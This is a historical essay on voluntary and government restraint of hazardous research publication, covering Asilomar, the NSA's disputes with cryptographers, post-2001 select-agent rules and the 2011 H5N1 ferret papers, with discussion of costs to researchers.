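In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their own experiments. They had learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack and other colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect laboratory workers, so Berg did not carry out that step. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then asked scientists to halt such experiments until an international conference had considered the risks.

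Scientists worldwide complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and drew up voluntary guidelines. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment had to be. The participants ruled out a few experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, but most work could resume.

A lab loses less by joining a pause that binds every lab than by waiting alone. In the earlier worked example, most of the loss from waiting came from the risk that a rival would publish first. If all labs stop and restart together, no rival can use the interval to get ahead, so each lab mainly loses time. Labs closest to the banned experiments still lose somewhat more, since they have the most to postpone. The arrangement also depends on labs trusting that the pause will be short and that others will comply. In 1939,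 Joliot did not trust others to comply.

The biologists feared a laboratory accident more than the misuse of published results, so they limited experiments rather than papers. They could still publish what they had already found, and nobody had to give up credit for finished work.

### The 1977 letter and the symposium

Cryptographers had a harder problem, because the supposed danger lay in their papers. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) did most of the advanced work on codes in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own.

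In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the separate key that decrypts it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical version, RSA. It relied on two large prime numbers that a computer could multiply quickly but had no known fast way to recover from their product. Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency had regarded their technique as classified.

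In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that IEEE authors might face prosecution under arms export law, which covered cryptographic equipment and technical information about it. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

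Hellman had already tried not to interfere with the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. As with the Pennsylvania physicists' book, identifying what was secret would have revealed part of it.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could legally publish. Schwartz thought he could, although the arms export law left some doubt. By Hellman's account, Schwartz added informally that Stanford would defend him in court, but if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

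Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell on 10 October. Schwartz advised them not to speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would be harder on a young PhD student than on a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman give the papers, and they stood on the stage while he spoke. The government took no action. Hellman took on a risk that his students were less able to bear, but they lost the chance to present their own work at the start of their careers.

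According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Rivest stopped mailing preprints of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. He and his co-authors soon decided to present the work and resumed the mailing. There was little left to withhold, because *Scientific American* had already described the system in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

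### Secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

The NSA had more power over inventors who applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device with help from a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant. The university's research foundation applied for a patent, and in April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The order did not include a reason, a duration or instructions for appealing.

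The House Committee on Government Operations investigated the case for its report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Davida told its subcommittee that he had to name everyone he had sent the work to, which meant involving colleagues in the order. A departmental secretary might have mailed his technical report to anyone who asked, and Davida worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

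The Patent Office lifted the order in June, after newspapers across the country had reported it. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in the open literature. He also said that the question of a secrecy order would not have arisen if Davida had published in academic journals.

Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order on a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. They had developed it in a garage with their own money and expected to sell it for $200, when comparable devices cost several thousand, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. NSA reviewers disagreed about whether it was a threat. Inman chose secrecy because he believed doubtful cases should be settled in favour of national security.

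The order stopped the inventors from marketing the scrambler for almost six months. They had spent $33,000 developing it, and lawyers' fees added another $30,000. When the Patent Office rescinded the order in October 1978, they had only a few days left to apply for foreign patents and could afford to apply only in Canada. Inman later said the dispute had helped the scrambler's marketing prospects.

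The group did not apply for a patent on their next product, an encryption device for home computers. Instead, they removed the identifying numbers from its components and sealed the components in epoxy to make the design harder to copy. Governments grant patents partly to get inventors to disclose their work, but the secrecy order led this small firm to disclose less.

Inventors could in principle claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called that right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders. It had denied ten and settled only three before they reached court. Defence agencies argued that an inventor who had meant to sell only to the government lost nothing if the government chose not to use the invention.

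Inman tightened the NSA's procedures so that a board of senior staff had to agree to any new order, and by 1980 the agency had only seven in force. In a 1979 speech he said that any new limits on publishing cryptography should come with "full, fair and prompt compensation" for lost economic benefits, and that the government should carry the burden of proof. An academic who lost credit rather than sales would presumably have received nothing under that formula.

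### The court order against *The Progressive*

Inman told *Science* in 1978 that he wanted powers over cryptography like those the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear weapons data. A 1979 case tested how far such powers went. A court temporarily barred *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb, then lifted the order after a newspaper published similar information.

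The order bound the magazine but could not stop other people from putting the same public facts together. The case may also have encouraged them to try, since any reader could infer from it that the article was worth suppressing. In Bostrom's terms, the government had created an attention hazard. Because the government dropped the case, the appeal judges never decided whether it could lawfully ban publication of privately developed ideas. The case did show that a judge might temporarily impose such a ban when the subject was the hydrogen bomb.

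The government's legal position was weaker for cryptography, because no law made private work on codes secret from the moment it was created. In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The opinion was not public until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

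The subcommittee's parent committee also cited a case that gave reason to doubt official claims of danger. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it brought a judge several sealed envelopes, one inside another, containing a decoded North Vietnamese message as its gravest example of what publication would reveal. A reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings.

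Inman had a bill drafted to restrict cryptographic research, but it found no support. Hellman later said that even with a law, researchers could have given a hundred talks on a result before submitting it to a journal.

### Letters about grants

Research funding gave the NSA another way to influence what academics published. Since 1977 the NSF had let NSA staff review proposals on cryptography. In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals by Adleman and Rivest, saying that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men contact the NSA for support instead.

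On 14 August an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman called the next day and offered to pay for the work. Adleman did not want the NSA's money, because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. Inman told *Science* that the two proposals had simply looked like good ones to start an NSA grant programme with. That may have been one motive, but the danger of publication had also come up in the letters.

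The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 with a new condition. He had to tell the foundation about any results that might need classification and withhold them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the wording, partly because it already sent its cryptographic results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981 under terms that both sides accepted.

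The fixed limit at least let authors predict what they would lose by waiting. If Hill and Stein's figures for protein structures are any guide, an author would lose few citations from a two-month delay, but could lose the whole paper if it were then classified. Screening proposals was also unreliable. NSA reviewers had approved the earlier grant that helped pay for RSA because Rivest's proposal was so general that they did not see where it might lead.

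### The voluntary review scheme

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's urging and with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of the outside members sought a security clearance, so they had to take the NSA's account of the danger on trust. The group voted 7–1 to design a system of restraint before deciding whether it wanted one.

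The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial. Wallerstein describes the terms:

- The NSA would say which subjects interested it, after consulting the technical societies, and invite authors to send in manuscripts.
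- Authors would submit a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
- The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays that it wanted.
- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and publishers could decline to take part, or take part and ignore the advice.

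Landau adds that the NSA was not bound by the five reviewers' advice either. The terms included no compensation for an author who agreed to cut or withhold a paper, but they protected priority fairly well because the journal could consider a manuscript while the NSA read it. Szilard's 1939 plan also aimed to protect priority, but it would have held papers back indefinitely.

An earlier case suggests why authors wanted a deadline and an explanation. Cipher Deavours, a mathematics professor in New Jersey, sent the NSA a 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He asked for an answer in about two weeks. About three months later, an official telephoned to ask him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours told House staff that he was willing to hold the paper back but wanted a decent reason.

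Davida, who represented the IEEE's computer society in the study group, was the only member to reject the scheme. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with a direct use, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The NSA thought two had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases with the authors. Landau, writing about two years after the scheme began, reported 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. The counts may differ because they cover different periods or kinds of submission, but both suggest that the NSA objected to only about one paper in twenty.

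These figures cover only authors who chose to take part. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, encouraged its authors to submit papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had. Nobody could count the projects that researchers had avoided because they expected trouble.

An ACM panel report (1994) found that the two-year trial was still running after more than a decade. Some authors had not published papers because the NSA asked them not to, but the panel found that such requests were few and saw no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council also wrote in 1996 that the scheme was still in effect, though it relied on the ACM panel. Inman later recalled that the review had lasted a decade and then broken down as the uses of cryptography multiplied. These accounts differ most likely because authors gradually stopped using the scheme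 without anyone formally ending it.

By then some academics had found the NSA helpful. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method that lets people prove their identity without revealing their secret code. Shamir and two colleagues had developed it in Israel and already presented it at conferences in several countries. The order required them to warn every American who had seen it, and the organisers of a forthcoming conference might have to destroy their copies of the paper. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the Army had requested the order and that the NSA apparently helped to get it removed.

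### The dispute in hindsight

Inman argued that the NSA could do its work only while other governments used codes it could break, though he could not show his evidence in public. If American academics published stronger methods or new attacks, those governments might adopt the methods or discover weaknesses in their own codes. Published research might also expose the principles behind American codes, which the government could not quickly replace. Some of its equipment in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new systems to last until 2030. Inman said that the government had already worked out the ideas published so far, usually years earlier, but that his staff worried about how far the same academics might get in the next ten years.

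Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war. But he argued that banks and other businesses now sent valuable information between computers and needed protection that the government would not provide. He cited an estimate that the NSA could break only 4% of the messages it intercepted, so keeping public codes weak would gain it little. The United States, as the most computerised country, also had the most to lose. In 1972 and 1973, according to Landau, the Soviet Union had bought record amounts of American grain, helped by information from tapped calls to the Department of Agriculture.

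The damage seems to have been smaller than the NSA feared, at least at first. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that outsiders had adopted the new methods slowly, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. After foreign spies stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he faced the choice again he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach private companies. His account is good support for the researchers' side because he was their chief opponent, but the records that would show what the NSA lost remain secret.

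Hellman later regretted how he had made his own decision. He recalled telling himself to "forget about what's right" because he would never again have so much influence on society. He still thought his predictions had proved correct, but the prospect of recognition had made him a poor judge of the risk.

Commercial cryptography grew steadily. In 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher based on an IBM design, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. A company was founded in 1981 to sell RSA, and by 1991 its customers included Apple, IBM and Microsoft. By 2014 RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic.

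The NSA meanwhile relied more on other controls. While the standard was being designed, it had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made it easier to guess, and they compromised on 56. In 1996, export rules still covered most products with keys longer than 40 bits. These measures let academics publish and shifted more of the burden to companies that sold encryption abroad and to customers with weaker protection.

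### Classified or open

By the early 1980s officials were also trying to limit the spread of unclassified research in other fields. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used export rules to keep Soviet and East European scientists out of a conference in California on a new kind of computer memory. Other foreign scientists had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

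The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson to examine the conflict. The Corson report of 1982 concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. It recommended limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

In an appendix to that report, Wallerstein explained why the NSA's review scheme would be hard to copy. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject, used it daily, and rarely found a problem. Other fields had no such agency and published far more papers. The Commerce Department estimated that Americans had published 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978.

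In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which established that the government should restrict the results of federally funded fundamental research only by classifying them. The Congressional Research Service still described this as federal policy in 2013.

The rule protects authors from some of the pressures of the previous decade. An official who dislikes a paper must formally classify it, and can't just add a vague condition to a grant or suggest that publication might be illegal. Researchers whose work is unclassified can plan to publish it and get credit for it. The rule also puts more of the burden on the government, because only some agencies can classify research. The NSF, for example, could not, and had to refer doubtful results to agencies that could.

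The same rule leaves the government few ways to handle a paper that is valuable as a whole but contains one hazardous passage. Classifying the paper would deny the author credit and keep the result from other scientists, while leaving it open would make the hazardous passage available to everyone. Redaction, a short delay or managed access might suit such a paper better, but officials can only ask for them. The author has no assurance of compensation for agreeing and is free to refuse and publish at once. American officials faced this problem again in 2011 with the bird flu papers.

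## Biology after the anthrax letters, 2001–2010

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but nobody had a complete one. Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security* that since 1997 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had registered only laboratories that sent or received dangerous agents, so a lab that kept anthrax but never shipped it did not have to tell anyone.

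The sender of the anthrax letters probably did not need a journal article. The FBI later identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who had been a researcher at an Army laboratory for 30 years and died before prosecutors could charge him. But the letters made people worry about the next attack, and *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) describes three papers from 2001 and 2002 that looked as if they might help someone plan it. Australian scientists trying to control mice had unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals, which raised the fear that someone could do the same with smallpox. Another team built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and a third studied a smallpox protein that might help in designing treatments or in making a related virus more dangerous. Critics wanted journals to refuse such papers or cut the methods. The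 researchers and editors replied that the benefits outweighed the risks and that other scientists need the methods to check a result.

### The laws on listed agents

Congress regulated biological agents but not the publication of research on them. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to hold a biological agent without a peaceful reason such as research. It also barred some people from a list of organisms and toxins that officials call select agents, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, users of illegal drugs, and citizens of countries that the US government considered sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents. A second law, in June 2002, closed the gap that the FBI had found. CDC's *HHS, USDA Establish New Regulations for Use of Select Biological Agents* (2002) announced that any facility that possessed a select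 agent now had to register.

The detailed rule, published in the Federal Register (2002), limited each registration to particular agents, activities and places. A lab needed approval before it added a worker or changed a study's objectives. Everyone with access to the agents had to pass a government background check, and inspectors could arrive without notice. The health secretary also had to approve two kinds of genetic experiment in advance.

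Brickley reports in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the agencies that drafted the rule counted 1,653 laboratories with listed agents and expected the first year to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400. The institutions had to pay most of that themselves. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies about the rules, mainly the stricter versions of 2012 and 2017. Research institutions generally paid for their own locks, barriers and alarms, and maintaining them cost about as much as buying them. Universities and veterinary laboratories could get no federal grants for maintenance, and public health laboratories could get very little.

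Companies fared better. Small drug and vaccine developers hired contract laboratories to do the regulated experiments, and those laboratories included the cost of security in their fees. The government funded most of this work, so it ended up paying. But Berger and colleagues point out that higher fees meant less research unless the biodefence budget grew. They spoke to too few people to estimate how common any of these problems was.

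In a survey of select-agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had used research funds for the required security upgrades. The rules also caused delays. *'Select agent' clearances delayed*, in The Scientist, reported that in October 2003 the American Society for Microbiology asked the government to postpone the deadline for full compliance because too few researchers had been vetted. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said she had waited about a month for access to its highest-security rooms in 1998. By 2010 a new worker waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security room, though the Army had added requirements of its own.

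Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was among the first people to face prosecution. He had kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He avoided prison, but Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that his record might end his hopes of a military career.

Other scientists gave up their collections or their projects. Diagnostic laboratories did not have to register if they destroyed a culture, or passed it to a registered laboratory, within seven days of the diagnosis, and destroying it was easier. John Galgiani of the University of Arizona wanted to know why valley fever, a fungal lung disease, had become an epidemic in the south of the state. According to The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research*, the laboratories that used to send him patient samples were destroying the samples instead, and his research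 stopped. Neither he nor the patients had any part in the laboratories' decision.

It is unclear how many projects ended this way. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* (2009) mentions an earlier study in which all 28 scientists who responded had dropped at least one select-agent project because of the rules. The group was small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after a 2005 update, but about 400 facilities were still registered in 2007. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

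The benefit is harder to measure because nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, of a sample that a shipping company had destroyed. Even with the rules, anyone with some training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature, and a background check would not necessarily have stopped an insider like Ivins.

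### Editors, the Fink report and NSABB

Journal editors tried to show that they could handle such papers themselves. In January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences brought them together with security experts and officials, and the editors of *Science*, *Nature*, the academy's *Proceedings* (*PNAS*) and the ASM journals then published a joint statement. They agreed that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, that the fear of misuse was legitimate, and that journals should set up ways to review worrying manuscripts. They also agreed that an editor should have a paper modified or reject it if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit.

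The first of these principles is hard to reconcile with the last, because the most hazardous part of a paper is often the detail that others need to reproduce it. The ASM journals put reproducibility first. By 2008 they had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts, and authors had made minor changes to four. Two more papers never appeared because their authors would not provide the full methods. The society believed that publishing work nobody could repeat would undermine science. Authors who wanted to leave out a dangerous step therefore had to include it or give up the paper and the credit that came with it.

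Journals asked few authors to limit what they published. *Nature* and its sister journals received 74,000 biology papers from 2004 to 2008 and identified 28 as dual-use concerns, or about one in 2,600. *Science* and *PNAS* each found about one a year. Satyanarayana reported in 2011 that no journal had yet rejected a paper because of the security risk. Journal staff and unpaid reviewers did the screening.

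A National Academies committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, wanted the checks to begin earlier. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, identified seven classes of experiment, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs or help it spread. The committee recommended that informed scientists discuss such experiments before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full detail. It gave universities' existing biosafety committees the main responsibility for review and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also wanted to keep NSDD-189, Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research.

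A biologist who changes an experiment after a committee reviews the proposal loses an idea and some preparation, much less than one who withholds a finished paper, who may lose years of work and credit for being first. But a committee can only judge the results it expects. The Australian researchers had not expected their mousepox virus to kill vaccinated mice, so a reviewer might have approved the project, much as the NSA had approved the grant that led to RSA.

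The institutions would pay for most of this review. Berger and colleagues warn against counting only the dangerous projects when estimating the cost, because a biosafety committee has to look at every proposal to find them. The government did not make the Fink committee's scheme compulsory during the rest of the decade, but some scientists yielded to concerns anyway. In at least one case, reviewers at the National Institutes of Health raised the possibility of misuse, and the investigators withdrew their proposal and never did the work.

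The health department did follow another of Fink's recommendations in 2004, when it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which later became known for its votes on bird flu papers. The department paid for the board and asked it to develop criteria for identifying and communicating dual-use research. NSABB could advise against publishing a paper, but it could not stop an author from publishing or compensate one who followed its advice.

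### The flu virus and the milk supply

In 2005 *Science* received a paper from researchers who had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. They used its genetic sequences, the last of which *Nature* published at about the same time. The work could help explain why the virus was so deadly and how to prepare for another like it, but it could also help someone recreate an extinct disease.

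The health secretary asked NSABB for advice. The board unanimously decided that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk, and *Science* published the paper with an editorial about the security questions. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that he would have published it even if the board had said no. He had the right to do so because the government had not classified the work, but his remark showed that the board's advice would count only if an editor agreed with it.

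Withholding the paper would also have achieved little unless *Nature* withheld the sequence, because published work on poliovirus had already suggested that a sequence might be enough to make a virus. Each journal could publish independently, so restraint would have required both editors to agree. In the same year, the government added the reconstructed virus to the select-agent list. Researchers would have to register to work with the virus, although anyone could still read how it had been reconstructed.

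The milk dispute went further, because this time the government opposed publication. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford had mathematically modeled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. After *PNAS* accepted their paper, the health department asked the journal not to publish it. The paper fit none of the Fink committee's seven classes, which covered experiments on microbes, so a biosafety committee screening for those classes would not have found it.

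*PNAS* held the paper for about a month while the academy's leaders met officials, then published it. In an accompanying editorial, Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued that a simple web search already turned up the critical information and that the analysis would help the government and industry protect the milk supply. If he was right about the search, withholding the paper would have kept little from a terrorist. But a model that brings scattered facts together can still save an attacker work. The government's objection also gave the paper more publicity than most mathematical models get.

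Wein and Liu probably lost little by waiting a month because they had no obvious rival. A long delay would have been riskier for the flu team, since the sequences were about to become public and other laboratories could have used them.

Critics doubted that editors should have the last word. Scientists and editors have an interest in publishing, and they usually know little about terrorists' plans and abilities. Security officials may know more about the threat but may not understand the science well enough to judge a paper. Satyanarayana, himself a journal editor, thought the decision needed both groups, along with lawyers, ethicists and members of the public. He doubted scientists would manage it alone, because the United States had needed a congressman to intervene over misconduct in biomedical research.

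### Fewer papers for the money

The best attempt to measure how the laws affected research came from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a pneumonia-causing bacterium that is not a select agent. They excluded review articles and other papers that the rules would not have affected, counted authors and institutions, and compared the number of papers with the research funding the US government had awarded.

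By most measures the field had grown. Scientists published more papers a year on both agents, and new authors entered the field. The work spread to more institutions, and they collaborated more. Many people had expected the work to become concentrated in a few large institutions that could afford the security.

However, output per dollar fell sharply. The first two columns are averages that Morse reports from the study, and the last is calculated from them.

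| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002 as a multiple of the earlier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 in research money before 2002 and about $333,000 afterwards. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study that produced these figures, blamed the regulations. Money meant for experiments went to guards, cameras and walls. The researchers she interviewed all complained of paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. They had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same lab.

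*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, though no select-agent rule applied to it, so something else must have raised costs in biology generally. Morse suggests that universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. If this trend affected all three fields equally, dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella*, the control, removes its effect. The remaining rise is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola, which makes the Ebola result in particular much less dramatic.

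The control cannot remove the effect of increased biodefence funding, because research on *Klebsiella* received no comparable increase. Anthony Fauci, who ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said in *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines* that the government had spent $50 million to $75 million on biodefence preparedness in 2000 and 2001. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* put his institute's bioterrorism budget at $270 million in 2002 and at least $1.5 billion in 2003.

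A sudden increase in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar without any new rules. In a hypothetical field, raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million might increase output from 17 papers to 30, but reduce papers per million dollars from 17 to three. New laboratories need buildings and equipment before they can publish, and their first papers may come out years after the grant. The National Academies counted nearly 500 lead researchers in the regional biodefence centres that Fauci's institute set up from 2003, and most of them were new to the subject. Some of the money also went into developing drugs and vaccines, which requires expensive animal tests and may yield a product rather than papers.

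The rules alone also can't easily explain why the cost per paper rose far more for anthrax than for Ebola, since the government applied the same controls to every select agent until 2012. Anthrax may have received a larger or faster increase in funding. Ebola laboratories may also have had less security to add, because they already worked at the highest level of containment. Separating the effect of the rules from that of the money would require studying an organism that attracted biodefence funds but was not on the select agent list.

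Two other findings have similar problems. Dias and colleagues found that authors entered and left select-agent research faster than before, but found no such change among *Klebsiella* researchers. They may have left because of the paperwork, but new funding also attracts graduate students who move on after their degrees. American scientists also wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, and Casman attributed the decline to the laws. But the decline was in research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, which the select-agent rules should have affected least, and joint papers on Ebola increased.

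The rules almost certainly made this research slower and more expensive, since researchers described the extra work and universities had to pay for it. But the increase the study reported, "two to five times", combines the cost of the rules with the effects of a very large and sudden budget. Morse, who had helped design the original rules and so had some stake in defending them, also concluded that measuring their financial effect would need further analysis.

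### What scientists said they gave up

These counts leave out papers that were never written. For its 2009 report, a National Academies committee surveyed scientists with help from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It invited 10,000 of the association's life scientists, and 1,570 (15.7%) completed the questionnaire. Including people who answered only part of it, 1,744 said whether they had changed their research because they feared that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. They could name more than one change.

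| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left an area of research altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Changed a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Changed a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
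| Decided against presenting research at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |
| At least one of these | 260 | 15% |

Most of this restraint happened long before a paper reached a journal. The 24 scientists who never submitted a manuscript are missing from editors' statistics, and they could not claim credit for the result or for their caution. Among respondents who considered their own work dual-use, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the others. Among those who had worked with select agents, 24% had.

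The survey drew too few replies to show that 15% of American life scientists had changed their research. People who worried about the subject were probably more likely to answer. A quarter of the respondents said they had worked with select agents at some time, whereas the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of the country's life scientists could legally be doing so. Some of that gap has other explanations, such as work done before registration began, but it suggests that the sample included too many people close to the problem. This bias affects the 38% figure less because that figure covers only dual-use researchers, though the more cautious among them may still have been more likely to reply.

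At least 260 of the 10,000 people surveyed, or 2.6%, had made changes, even if none of those who didn't answer had, assuming that the 260 reported their reasons accurately. That was far more than specialists expected. In an informal poll at a 2008 biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten scientists in the United States had taken such steps.

Many respondents doubted that the government was controlling the right thing. Only 36% thought that terrorists had carried out few biological attacks because they lacked access to the agents, while 75% thought they preferred other weapons. Half believed that someone with college-level training could make a harmful agent using information from the internet, and 40% believed the same of journal articles. But 57% wanted journals to have a policy on dual-use papers, and only 16% thought that any journal in their field asked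 reviewers to check for dual-use risks.

The colleagues and students whom the 72 respondents had turned down bore part of the burden of restraint, and may never have learned why they were refused. Some respondents wrote comments objecting to training scientists from certain countries or letting foreign students into American laboratories, and the committee found these comments disturbing. A student refused a place on those grounds could lose the training, the publications and the start of a career.

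## The bird flu papers and the research pauses, 2011–2017

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passed from one person to another, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately reached a similar result. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

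The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not know that the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. Ehrlich (2014) recounts in *H5N1* that the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department (HHS), which asked NSABB for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, thinks the funders should have noticed the problem much earlier, because the work clearly fell within the classes of experiment the Fink committee had listed in 2004.

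### A plan for approved readers

In December 2011, after hundreds of hours of discussion, NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers' general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also urged the government to set up a secure way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. HHS endorsed this managed access and began working out how to provide it, but soon concluded it was not feasible for these two papers.

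American law was one obstacle to restricting the papers. Under NSDD-189, the government could either classify them or leave them unrestricted, and it could hardly classify work that two university laboratories had done openly. Export rules made a partial restriction risky for the universities. Fundamental research is exempt from those rules only if scientists ordinarily share it widely and no government agency reviews it for security before publication. Without the exemption, a laboratory might need a licence to discuss its results with a foreign colleague in the same building, and violations could lead to fines or prison.

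The plan also threatened the supply of virus samples. An international agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, links countries' supply of flu samples to a share in the benefits of the research. A country that could not read the results of research on its samples might stop sending them. The World Health Organization (WHO) thought this would damage pandemic preparations everywhere.

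Somebody would also have had to decide who should receive the details. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* attributes the failure mainly to the lack of an authority both able and willing to do this, since one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international. Such an authority would also have had to store the material, check credentials for years and punish leaks. The editors of *Science* supported an international system of this kind, but the editors of *Nature* said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future.

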